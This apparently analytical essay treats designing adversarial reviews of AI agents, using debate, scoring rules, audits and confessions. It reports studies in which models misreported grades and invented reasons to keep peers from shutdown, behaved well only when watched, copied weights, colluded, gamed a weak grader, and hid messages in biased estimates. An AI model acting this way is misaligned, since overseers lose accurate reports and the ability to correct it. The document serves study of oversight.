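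In the purchasing case, the counter-advocate could list what the agent reported and what the supplier recorded for every order, then count the hidden failures. The agent would dispute one entry and the manager would check it. If the rule were applied strictly, the counter-advocate could lose a case built on fifty hidden failures because it misread one invoice. The company could let the counter-advocate withdraw that entry if the rest still supported its conclusion, but the company would then need to check more than one entry.

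Some steps call for judgment. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one study as clearly flawed. It estimates a 75% chance that a person would agree. If its opponent objects, human raters examine that study, and the first model wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in many such estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the conclusion to be stable, meaning that a small change in the probabilities of individual judgments changes the probability of the final answer by at most *K* times as much. The number of judgments needed for the disputed step grows with *K*². Even when *K* is 1, the published protocol estimates the probability to within 1/600, which takes millions of judgments. A company would have to accept a much rougher estimate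 and give up the formal guarantee.

The method also assumes that the case splits into steps a person can check, and that people could check the whole argument given enough time. A count of hidden orders splits this way, but a claim that the agent meant to deceive the manager may not. The models must predict human judgments very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge answers some questions wrongly. They also note that a dishonest model with enough computing power may quickly produce an argument that would take an honest one impractically long to refute.

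*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater whose steps are all correct can still manipulate the judge, pursuing a second aim by choosing which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In the paper's model of debate with cross-examination, a debater slightly biases its estimates to convey information about an unrelated question. Each bias is too small to make the debater lose, but the information can accumulate over many rounds. Comparing estimates across rounds makes a persistent bias easier to detect, but gives the judge more work. A counter-advocate might similarly prove its case using only failures that involve one supplier, and leave the manager with an unfair impression of that supplier.

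### Opponents, fines and the right of reply

A company that relies on fines has to pay for the checking, whereas an opponent has its own reasons to look for false claims. In an extension of Dewatripont and Tirole's economic model, opposed advocates whose rewards depend only on the final decision monitor each other, which leaves less room for manipulation. In that model, this works better than penalising manipulation that comes to light or creating an agency to monitor a neutral investigator.

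In the penalty condition, an able opponent raises *d* because it knows where to look, but it can also raise *e* because it has just as much reason to attack true claims. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) study this danger in court. In their model, two parties search for evidence, and each can withhold what it finds but cannot lie. There may be only one suggestive item, or there may also be a second that settles the question. When the party with the burden of proof presents only the first item, its opponent cross-examines, asking questions meant to suggest that it is hiding the second. The questions are imperfect, so an honest party sometimes looks evasive.

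If the questioned party cannot reply, its opponent chooses the harshest questioning that will still persuade the judge. A failed examination then leaves the judge exactly undecided, so the questioning replaces some undeserved wins with undeserved losses without reducing errors overall. Decisions get worse because both sides also search less for evidence. The opponent can rely on questions instead, and the party with the burden of proof is less likely to win with what it finds.

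The table gives Fluet and Lanzi's worked example, in which a judge who saw all the evidence would be right 85% of the time. They try two kinds of questioning, one that tends to suggest honesty and one that tends to suggest concealment.

| Procedure | Party with burden of proof finds evidence | Opponent finds evidence | Honest party fails questioning | Concealing party fails questioning | Correct decisions |
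|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 86% | 50% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Tends to suggest honesty, no reply | 79% | 31% | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
| Tends to suggest honesty, with reply | 84% | 41% | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |
| Tends to suggest concealment, no reply | 76% | 13% | 65% | 99% | 71.7% |
| Tends to suggest concealment, with reply | 83% | 38% | 19% | 65% | 76.0% |

A right of reply repairs most of the damage, but only one of the two cases ends with better decisions than there would be with no questioning. The party with the burden of proof still searches less than it would if nobody could question it.

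In the purchasing case, the counter-advocate has the burden of proof because the manager leaves the agent running by default. The agent could fairly ask how many months of records the counter-advocate searched before it found a mismatch. But without a chance to answer fully, a counter-advocate that had shown everything might still seem to be hiding something, and the manager would then miss more faults. A right of reply therefore matters for the counter-advocate as well as for the AI under review, whose replies helped a weak judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. The manager could also ask the questions, which in Fluet and Lanzi's model works as well as questioning by the opponent followed by a reply.

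A complete log of the counter-advocate's searches would answer the agent's question directly. But Fluet and Lanzi note that the ability to withhold bad news is often part of the incentive to search, so the log could make the manager's evidence more honest but also reduce the amount of it.

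## Leniency, rivalry and who chooses the counter-advocate

Most of the calculations so far assume that the counter-advocate cares only about the reward the company assigns. But a model may be reluctant to see another AI shut down, and a red team may want more work from the client or hope to sell it a replacement. How much these motives distort a review depends partly on how much of the assigned reward the counter-advocate would lose by acting on them.

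Suppose the counter-advocate has compared the purchasing agent's reports with the suppliers' accounts. If they don't match, it believes the probability of a fault is 0.40, and a lenient counter-advocate could report just under 0.20 to keep the agent running. If they match, it believes the probability is about 0.05, and a hostile counter-advocate could report just over 0.20 to get the agent corrected. The table shows the average cost of each false report, assuming the manager believes it and the company eventually learns the truth.

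| Reward | Cost of sparing the agent after a mismatch | Cost of condemning it after a clean comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reward of 1 | 1 | None (it gains 1) |
| Brier score | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1 for a correct "above 0.20", 0.25 for a correct "below" | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| A full share in the company's results | 1 | 0.76 |

Under the Brier score, the counter-advocate would hide the mismatch if it valued keeping the agent at only slightly more than 0.04. The rule with two statements resists leniency about six times as well, because its reward changes sharply at the manager's threshold. A verdict reward resists leniency better still, but it strengthens a hostile motive. The company therefore needs some idea of whether a counter-advocate is likely to be lenient or hostile before it chooses the reward.

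### Models that went easy on other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested whether eight models would protect another AI from shutdown. They were OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and three open models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7). Each acted as an agent at a fictional company and had a task involving a second agent, its "peer". Doing the task faithfully would lead to the peer's shutdown, and nobody told the models to protect the peer.

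In one of the two grading tasks, the model read a year of accounts and graded the peer's financial performance from A to C. The accounts showed steady losses, which called for a C, and a C meant the peer would be shut down. In the other, the model scored twenty of the peer's answers. Their true average score was below the 80% or 90% that the peer needed to stay in use.

The model also had a record of 47 rounds of games with the peer, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. In this record, a trusted peer had a score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral peer 5.2 and an untrusted peer 2.1. Both players had cooperated in 14 of the 15 prisoner's dilemma rounds when the peer was trusted, 7 when it was neutral and 2 when it was untrusted.

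The researchers measured inflation as the share of runs in which the model gave its peer a passing grade when the company's documents included the shutdown policy, minus the share when they said nothing about shutdown. If a model passed the peer in 30% of runs with the policy and 10% without it, inflation would be 20 percentage points. Subtracting removes marking errors that have nothing to do with shutdown.

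All eight models protected their peers in some way, and misreporting was one of the ways. They protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative, but protected cooperative ones more. The study's highest rate, 99%, covers every kind of protection, so we can't tell from it how often models inflated grades. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports a rate of 99.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, but that was for disabling a trusted peer's shutdown mechanism.

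Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right so that its peer would pass. Some models graded accurately only when they thought people were watching, and were lenient otherwise. According to Kahn, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. A company can respond to an open refusal by appointing another counter-advocate, but an inflated grade looks just like a report on a sound agent.

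Leniency also varies between models. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave shutdown decisions to four models. Some overrode the decision, some refused on principle, and some complied fully. A company could therefore test several candidates before choosing one.

Nobody yet knows why models do this. Kahn's possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, safety training that taught too broad an idea of harm, and a real preference for preserving other models. Google DeepMind had found that earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of reaching a goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer study, said her team's prompts contained no such language. The prompts did tell the model to keep working without asking permission, and the team later ran the tests without that passage.

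The later tests appear in *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* (2026), whose full title adds "in defiance of user instructions". In one version, the user asked the model to grade strictly from the financial data "without inflating any grades". In another, company policy required that any recommendation to shut down an agent follow strictly from the data. If a counter-advocate is lenient despite such instructions, the company has to rely on the counter-advocate's reward or on checks.

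The team also varied the peer's identity. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 each assessed a peer from their own family, one from a rival developer, a Llama model and a fictional model called Alpha. This tests whether models are more lenient toward their own family, for example whether a Gemini model protects another Gemini more than it protects a Llama.

### What the replication found

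In September 2026, another group published a replication covering five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and type of peer. In most tasks, protection again increased with trust, but the size of the effect was less stable. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran its tests on Gemini 3 Flash, perhaps because Google had changed the model.

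The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee whom the company would dismiss for a low score. Across four models, leniency towards the employee did not differ significantly from leniency towards an AI. This makes loyalty to other AIs a less likely explanation, though 50 runs per group are too few to rule out a moderate difference. When rates are near one half, two groups of that size must differ by about 20 percentage points for the gap to be clearly more than chance.

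Other results make it hard to predict which models will be lenient. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected their peers less, though the trend was uneven. Asking for more reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to protect a peer by copying its weights to another server, but made GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less likely to do so.

In all of these experiments, the researchers prompted the models but did not train any of them on a reward for winning or for accuracy. The results therefore show the leniency that a counter-advocate might start with, not how much would remain after training. Kenton and colleagues found that a reward can override a model's instructions, and a verdict reward might override leniency too. The Brier score would be less likely to do so, because it penalizes a false report near the threshold only slightly.

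Ordinary training may also change the form leniency takes without reducing it. The replication tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, after each of three successive stages of training. The combined rate of protective behaviour stayed between 15% and 18%, but the model copied its peer's weights less often and more often behaved well only when it thought someone was watching. None of those stages specifically rewarded accurate grading.

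### Choosing a rival's model or hiding the consequence

The replication gives little reason to expect that a company can avoid leniency by choosing a counter-advocate from a different developer than the purchasing agent's, since a model that is lenient towards a human employee may be just as lenient towards another developer's agent. Rewarding two lenient models for agreeing would not expose the problem, but the company could expose it with seeded cases by telling the counter-advocate that a faulty agent would be shut down and checking how often it reported the fault.

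Another approach is to hide the consequences of a bad report. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, asked three open models to judge the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions. One set mentioned no consequences. The others added that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of people.

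Gupta and colleagues report that unsafe verdicts fell by an average of 3.0 percentage points with the warning about retraining and 2.6 with the warning about shutdown. Averaging their detailed results for the two safety datasets gives smaller falls of about 2.2 and 1.3 points. On subtly harmful responses, where the right verdict was least obvious, the average falls were between 3 and 4 points. The judges also called slightly fewer clearly safe responses unsafe, so part of the effect was a general shift away from unsafe verdicts.

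The largest fall on the safety datasets, 9.8 points, came with the promise of wider deployment. The judges may therefore have been reacting to any mention of high stakes rather than trying to protect the model. A keyword search of one judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in 4,560 judgments. A manager could therefore easily miss this bias when reading a counter-advocate's reasoning.

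The effect is small compared with other problems in the purchasing case. The judges missed roughly a tenth of the subtly harmful responses they would otherwise have flagged. If a counter-advocate missed a tenth of mismatches, the total loss over a hundred reviews would rise from 25 to 26.5. Hiding the consequence is worth doing if it is easy, but it would not prevent the more deliberate inflation seen in the peer experiments if the model could work out the consequence from other documents.

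The company can't completely hide the consequence from a counter-advocate whose job is to argue for correction, but it may be able to hide the threshold. In the grading experiments, the models knew what score the peer needed and therefore how far to inflate it. A counter-advocate that believes the probability is 0.40 but doesn't know that the manager acts above 0.20 might have to report 0.05 to feel sure of saving the agent. Under the Brier score, it would lose about 0.12 by doing so, instead of the 0.04 it would lose by reporting 0.20. To hide the threshold, the company would have to give up the rule with two statements, because that rule reveals it.

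### A counter-advocate that gains from the correction

A rival developer has the opposite bias if it hopes to sell the company a replacement. Suppose each correction gives it a one-in-ten chance of a sale worth 2 on the company's scale. Each correction is then worth 0.20 to the rival, on top of whatever the company pays. That is more than the rival loses by condemning an agent after a clean comparison under the Brier score, and just more than it loses under the rule with two statements, but less than it loses under a full share in the company's results.

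The rival would have some reason to search even if the company paid it nothing. The original comparison leads to correction in 15% of reviews, so it would be worth 0.03 to the rival. The test chosen to win leads to correction in up to 50% of reviews and would be worth about 0.10. The prospect of a sale therefore has the same drawbacks as a verdict reward, and the company can't set how much the sale is worth to the rival. Barring the counter-advocate and its business partners from supplying the replacement would probably cost less than paying the rival enough to outweigh this incentive.

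A rival's model, unlike the rival itself, won't receive the profit from a sale, so it has no automatic reason to condemn a competitor's product. Its developer could train it to be harsh towards competitors, or might do so by accident if the training data often criticised them. The company could test for this by submitting the same records twice and changing only the name of the purchasing agent's developer, much as the peer experiments changed the name of the peer. Any consistent difference in the stated probability would suggest bias.

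A red team can be too lenient or too harsh, depending on whether it cares more about pleasing the client or making a striking finding. Asking it to declare its financial interests would reveal a planned sale but not necessarily these motives.

### Collusion over repeated reviews

Two opponents who meet often may find it easier to cooperate than to compete. Suppose the company gives the counter-advocate a reward of 1 for each correction and gives a separate defender a reward of 1 whenever the manager leaves the agent running. If the counter-advocate does the original comparison honestly, it wins fifteen reviews in a hundred. The two could instead skip the work by agreeing that the counter-advocate will make unsupported accusations in fifteen randomly chosen reviews and the defender won't contest them.

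If the manager accepts uncontested accusations, both sides win as often as before without the work of investigating. But the fifteen corrections now fall, on average, on 13.5 sound agents and only 1.5 faulty ones. The total loss is 47.5, compared with 25 in the honest comparison and 40 with no counter-advocate. The number of corrections would look normal, so the manager would need to check some of the undisputed accusations.

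An agreement like this lasts only if the two sides expect to keep meeting. When it is the defender's turn to lose, it could instead expose the false accusation and earn a reward of 1. If the agreement saves the defender 0.05 per review, conceding is worthwhile only if the defender expects about twenty more reviews with the same partner. The company can therefore remove the incentive to collude by changing the pairs often and not telling either side when they will meet again.

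Models might collude without making such a calculation. In the peer experiments, a stored record of past cooperation made them more protective, and a long series of reviews could produce a similar record. The company could give the counter-advocate no memory of earlier reviews with the same opponent, but then the counter-advocate could no longer learn that opponent's usual tricks. Two copies of one model might also settle on the same arrangement without communicating, because each could expect the other to reason as it did.

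Stopping agents from communicating can be hard. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had built an unauthorised message board and took unauthorised actions to help one another. They were not opponents in a debate, but their behaviour shows that agents can organise in ways their developer did not plan.

### True arguments that serve another aim

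A counter-advocate can also win honestly and still use the case to pursue something else. Holland and colleagues describe a debater that chooses its arguments to maximise

Φ + λΨ,

where Φ measures success at the assigned task, Ψ measures progress towards a hidden aim, and λ is the weight the debater gives to that aim. It considers only strategies that still succeed at the task often enough. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe but also wants people to blame poor maintenance. It can win with evidence that is entirely true and choose the parts that point towards maintenance.

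This can happen in the purchasing case because a verdict reward is the same whether the agent is retrained or permanently shut down. A lenient counter-advocate could win by presenting only small failures with an obvious technical fix, which would encourage the manager to retrain the agent and return it to use. A rival hoping to sell a replacement could present only the failures that made the agent look beyond repair. Both would be telling the truth and would receive the full reward.

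Holland and colleagues also work out how quickly a debater can convey a message hidden in small shifts to its probability estimates. The information conveyed grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the shift, until the message is clear. A debater that halves the shift to avoid detection therefore needs about four times as many rounds to convey the same amount.

They note that a reward for accurate estimates may not prevent this, because the debater may gain more from the hidden aim than it loses by being inaccurate. Their remedy lets the opponent challenge either a single estimate or the average error over many rounds. Averaging over 100 rounds can reveal a steady shift one tenth the size of the smallest detectable in a single estimate. In their model, an unbiased debater with a correct case still wins at least 60% of the time under this check, while one with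 a large enough steady shift wins at most one in 150 debates. Nobody has yet tested these mathematical results on trained models.

Averaging errors also can't reveal a biased choice of true records, because true records contain no errors to average. The company could instead compare the counter-advocate's examples with everything in its search log. Suppose the agent hid forty failed orders, ten of them large, and the counter-advocate presented four, all large. Four orders chosen at random would all be large only about once in 435 times. Choosing the most serious examples can be reasonable, but the manager should know that they aren't typical before deciding between retraining and shutdown.

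### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

The best evidence on handling a reviewer's outside motives comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher.

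The researchers then ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, a research organisation that evaluates development programmes, 233 of the plants entered a new system and the rest continued to choose and pay their auditors. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
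- An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accurate reports.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors in the new system reported more truthfully, and the share of plants they falsely reported as meeting the standards fell sharply. Changing the auditors' incentives also led the plants to pollute less.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The purchasing case helps separate their possible effects. Suppose half the red teams report every mismatch and half report only one in two. The strict teams produce a total loss of 25 per hundred reviews, and the lenient ones produce 32.5. A department that wants to keep its purchasing agent would keep hiring the lenient teams, even if no team changed its behaviour to please a client. Random assignment would reduce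 the average loss to 28.75.

But random assignment alone does not make lenient teams stricter. Central payment removes one reason for their leniency, because the department can no longer reward them for it. Repeat checks give them a reason to do the work, which a fixed fee does not. The checks should be unannounced, especially for models, because some models in the peer experiments graded honestly only when they expected someone to look.

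Developers of reviewing models need repeat business, so if the department that uses the purchasing agent also chooses the reviewing model, they have a reason to sell models that rarely recommend correction. The company could instead have its internal audit office, which does not depend on the agent, choose at random from several approved models.

Frontier AI developers still mostly make their own arrangements with outside assessors. OpenAI, for example, reached agreements with the four organisations that assess its models. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators fund red teams. Developers would then no longer pay the teams, but they might still choose them. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations have the skills and access to examine a frontier model, and some of them may already work for its developer or a competitor.

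The Gujarat auditors also had an easier question to answer, and a second agency could check their answer by returning to the plant and measuring the same kind of emission. In the purchasing case, a second reviewer could recount the mismatches but could not as easily determine whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. The old system had made auditors too lenient, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the same changes would restrain a reviewer who wanted to find fault.

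## Mixing rewards or splitting the job between several agents

A company that wants thorough searching and honest reports might reward partly for winning and partly for accuracy. It could also withhold the reward for winning until someone has checked the case, or assign searching, arguing and estimating to different agents.

### How much a mixture exaggerates

Let *m* be the weight on winning and 1 − *m* the weight on the Brier score. Suppose the counter-advocate works for many managers and doesn't know what probability each of them acts on. From its side, raising the stated probability *r* then raises the chance of winning steadily, by *k* for each unit. If its real belief is *q*, the part of its expected reward that depends on *r* is

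*mkr* − (1 − *m*)(*r* − *q*)²,

which is largest when

*r* = *q* + *mk*/[2(1 − *m*)].

With *k* = 1 and *m* = 0.2, the report that earns the most reward is 0.125 above the counter-advocate's real belief. A counter-advocate that has not investigated the purchasing agent has a belief of 0.10, so it reports 0.225. This is above the manager's threshold of 0.20, so a manager who took the report at face value would correct an agent that nobody had examined.

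The excess is the same for every belief, so a manager who knows *m* and *k* can subtract it. Subtracting doesn't change how much each extra unit is worth to the counter-advocate, so it keeps adding 0.125 and the manager's adjustment stays right. But if a scrupulous counter-advocate believes 0.30 and reports 0.30, the manager adjusts that to 0.175 and leaves the agent running.

The adjustment fails when the manager doesn't know *k*. If *k* could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, a report of 0.30 could come from a belief of 0.24 or 0.11, and the manager should correct the agent in only one of those cases. It also fails when many reports reach the ceiling of 1. At *m* = 0.2 this affects only beliefs above 0.875, but once *m* passes about 0.62, beliefs on both sides of 0.20 produce a report of 1, so subtraction can't separate them. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* finds the same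 pattern in a more general model: senders almost always inflate, and some pool on the highest messages however costly lying is.

The mixture also does little to encourage searching. The counter-advocate's beliefs average 0.10 whether or not it searches, so if its chance of winning rises at a constant rate with its report, searching doesn't change its average chance of winning. The comparison with the suppliers' accounts is worth only 0.013 to the counter-advocate, slightly less than the 0.016 under the Brier score alone.

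A fixed, published bar works better if it is high enough to allow for exaggeration. Suppose the manager wants to correct the agent when the counter-advocate's belief is above 0.20, and promises to do so only if the report is 0.70 or higher. Exaggerating from 0.20 to 0.70 lowers the counter-advocate's expected reward by 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.20, exactly what winning adds. It will therefore report at least 0.70 if its belief is above 0.20 and stay below the bar otherwise, as the manager wants. The comparison is now worth 0.032 to it, twice as much as under the Brier score. If the bar were 0.20, every counter-advocate with a lower belief would report just over 0.20, because winning would add 0.2 to its reward and the exaggeration would subtract at most 0.032.

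This method depends on the company knowing what a win is worth. If reputation made each win worth an extra 0.10 to a red team, the team would exaggerate any belief above about 0.09 to 0.70, and so would win corrections without investigating. The method also needs *m* to be below about 0.39, because otherwise the bar would have to be above 1. Other ways of softening the contest are no more certain to work. When Kenton and colleagues allowed draws, their preliminary runs did no better than training without a critic.

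### Paying for a win only if it survives an audit

Under conditional payment, the counter-advocate earns its prize for a correction only if a later audit supports the case. Suppose the audit is the replay of recorded orders described earlier, which exposes 70% of faulty agents and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The table sets the prize at 1 and shows what the counter-advocate would earn from three tests of the purchasing agent.

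| Test (per 100 reviews) | Corrections won | Paid for every win | Paid if the win survives | Same, with a charge of 0.22 if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original comparison | 15 | 15 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| A test that settles the matter | 10 | 10 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| The test chosen to win | 50 | 50 | 9.0 | 0 |

Making the prize conditional on the audit narrows the advantage of the test chosen to win but doesn't remove it, because the counter-advocate loses nothing when a needless correction fails the audit, and a few pass by luck. Adding a penalty for failure makes the most informative test earn the highest reward. With a penalty of 0.22, the counter-advocate just breaks even on a case where it thinks the probability that correction is needed is 0.20, so it gains nothing by winning weaker cases. The original comparison is then worth 0.024 per review, more than under the Brier score but far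 less than the 0.15 under a plain verdict reward.

The company can pay after the audit, or pay at once and reclaim the money if the case fails. The two are equivalent only if the recipient is patient and certain to repay. Suppose a red team values money due after the audit at 80% of its face value. If the company pays late, every prize and charge is worth 20% less to the red team. It still brings only cases above 0.20, but the comparison is worth 0.019 to it instead of 0.024.

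If the company pays at once, the prize keeps its full value and only the threat of repayment shrinks. The test chosen to win then earns 10 per hundred reviews, compared with 7.1 for the test that settles the matter. The same happens if there is a one-in-five chance that the red team will have closed or spent the money. Early payment therefore preserves the motive to search, which late payment weakens, but it reduces the motive to be careful.

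In model training, the delay is a problem for the trainers rather than the model, because trainers can't easily take back a reward after updating the model's weights. They can only apply a penalty later, to a model that has since changed. If the audit is a replay, they can run it before the update and avoid the problem.

Either arrangement depends on an audit that clears honest cases. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) raises a concern about using language models as auditors. Three models judged from a verified record whether a reporter was honest. They caught dishonest reporters but also rejected some honest ones, at rates that changed with irrelevant details such as the wording of the question. The models had to answer in a single step and might have done better if they could reason first.

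Suppose the audit in the purchasing case exposed only 35% of faulty agents. A counter-advocate that had found a real mismatch would then lose slightly, on average, by winning the correction, so it would do better to keep quiet. The audit also checks only whether the agent was faulty, so a misleading argument against a faulty agent still earns the prize.

### An investigator, an advocate and a forecaster

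The company could instead give each job to a different agent with its own reward. An investigator looks for faults and earns a set amount for each one that an independent check confirms. An advocate presents the case for correction and earns a verdict reward. A forecaster reads the evidence, states a probability and earns an accuracy reward, but never argues.

Splitting the job this way suits the weaknesses of each reward. The Brier score gives little reason to search for evidence, but the forecaster only has to read a file. An investigator rewarded for confirmed mismatches will turn up some innocent ones, but this does less harm when a forecaster tells the manager that a mismatch means a probability of 0.40, not 0.90. If the effort of making the comparison is equivalent to losing 0.05 of reward, the investigator needs about 0.33 for each mismatch to make the work worthwhile, because only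 15% of reviews turn one up. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to classify solutions much more easily than it learned to convince a judge of the truth, which is some reason to keep those two jobs separate.

The danger is that the investigator may leave signs that the purchasing agent is sound out of the file it gives the forecaster, because it isn't rewarded for finding them. If it searches ten months of records and files only the month with a mismatch, the forecaster will state 0.40 instead of about 0.15. The forecaster therefore needs the full search log, preferably one that the search tools produce automatically.

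The advocate will have an incentive to persuade the forecaster as well as the manager, because the forecaster's number influences the verdict. The company can prevent the advocate from doing so by sending the forecaster only the investigator's file, the results of the checks and the purchasing agent's reply to each claim.

The manager hears both the forecaster's number and the advocate's speech. If the manager can depart from the number freely, the advocate gains by persuading them to go beyond it, and much of the benefit of a separate forecaster disappears. If the number alone decides the case, the advocate can't affect the verdict, so rewarding it for the verdict gives it no reason to explain anything. A company could require the manager to name a specific item in the file that the forecaster misread before departing from the number. The forecaster still needs to be scored against an outcome,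 though, and correcting the AI hides that outcome.

Roles can also affect one another when a single model plays all of them. Kenton and colleagues warn that their generator and critic may interfere with each other's learning because they share weights, although separate weights would take twice the memory. *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses less memory by training an honest reporter in a small set of added weights. These weights stay switched off while the model does its main work, so training them cannot change how the model does that work.

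### Rewarding a separate confession

The closest test of rewarding two jobs separately was a small-scale experiment within one model. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a report after its main answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a violation.

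In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. As OpenAI defines it, this appears to be a share of all answers, so if the model misbehaved in a fifth of them, it would have failed to confess about 22% of its violations.

Another experiment used a weak grader for both the answer and the confession. The model had to alternate between sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. It learned to add "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, which fooled the grader. Yet its confessions became more accurate during this training, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

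Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then earns more reward on average. But if a false confession also fools the grader half the time, a true one earns more whenever the grader accepts it more than half the time, and showing how one cheated is usually easy. The paper compares the arrangement to a tip line on which the model can turn itself in and keep what it gained. This is the reverse of reclaiming the original reward after a confession, which would give the model a reason to stay silent.

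A company could ask the counter-advocate for a similar report on the searches it left out, the claims it doubts and its real probability estimate. In training, the judge could vote before anyone opened the report, so an honest report would not reduce the verdict reward. In a real review, the manager would want to read the report before deciding, and an honest one could then lose the case. The company would be relying on the counter-advocate to stay as honest as it was in training, when its report could not affect the verdict.

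Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training and found that a model that had misbehaved became more likely to name the instruction it had broken instead of saying it was unsure. That may reflect thoroughness as much as honesty. Results on deliberate underperformance seemed to get worse, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers without admitting why. They also point out that a model may answer honestly only the questions people think to ask. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, so a counter-advocate that mistook late deliveries for concealment would not know it had a mistake to confess.

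Later work suggests that the reward matters and that giving the model a form to fill in is not enough. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a hundred work logs in which a data query had never returned, each followed by a question that only the missing data could answer. He asked for an answer and a structured record with a place for unresolved matters, but did not train the model. The model mentioned the missing data in both the answer and the record in 30 cases, and in neither in the other 70. Yet when Rocchia asked it directly whether any data was missing, it reported the gap every time. This is one researcher's study of one kind of log, using a record format he designed.

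When a reward ignores candour, how candid a model becomes can also vary by chance between training runs. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that already tended to admit failure on arithmetic puzzles in 20 separate runs, rewarding only correct solutions. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Penalising the model for departing from its original behaviour on failed attempts made admissions more consistent but somewhat reduced puzzle-solving in models of this size. By analogy, two counter-advocates trained on the same verdict reward could win equally often but differ greatly in how readily they admit a weak case.

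Confessions from the AI under review also need care, because a sound model may confess too. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed to four traits, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives an example of a control model describing a specific, sinister-sounding aim that nobody had trained into it.

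Suppose every faulty purchasing agent confesses. A confession then raises the probability of a fault from 0.10 to 0.82 if 2.5% of sound agents also confess, but only to 0.36 if 20% do. A counter-advocate rewarded for the verdict would have an incentive to keep questioning a sound agent until it confessed.

### Making one side state probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, one model does the arguing and an opposing model does the estimating. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed it for cases where a dishonest debater hides an error that neither side can find. For example, a debater can argue that a large number is prime by dividing the smaller numbers into ranges and claiming that none of them contains a factor. A quick test may prove that the number is not prime without showing which range holds the factor, so the opponent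 can't point to the false step.

The prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims. The estimator only states probabilities for them. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims to break down further, and says whether the estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. At the last step, human judgment settles the claim. If *p* is the estimate and *y* is 1 when the claim holds and 0 when it doesn't, the prover earns

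*y* − *p* for saying "too low", *p* − *y* for saying "too high", and 0 for "about right",

and the estimator loses the same amount. Suppose claims like the disputed one are true 40% of the time and the estimator states 0.60. By saying "too high", the prover earns 0.20 on average. If the estimator states 0.40, the prover can expect nothing from either objection. In earlier rounds, the estimates for the smaller claims take the place of human judgment, so the prover can also earn by spotting that the estimates contradict each other.

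The estimator no longer has to find the hidden error. In the prime number example, it can assign a small probability of error to each range, and the prover can't show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable. But the estimates are only as good as the prover's ability to catch mistakes, because a mistake the prover can't detect doesn't lower the estimator's reward on average. A scoring rule gives a stronger guarantee when the truth is known.

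Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if its argument is stable. An argument is stable, here as in debate with cross-examination, if small errors don't overturn it. An honest estimator can win on average against a false argument, even an unstable one, using about as much computation as the prover. The protocol therefore rejects true arguments that depend on every step being exactly right.

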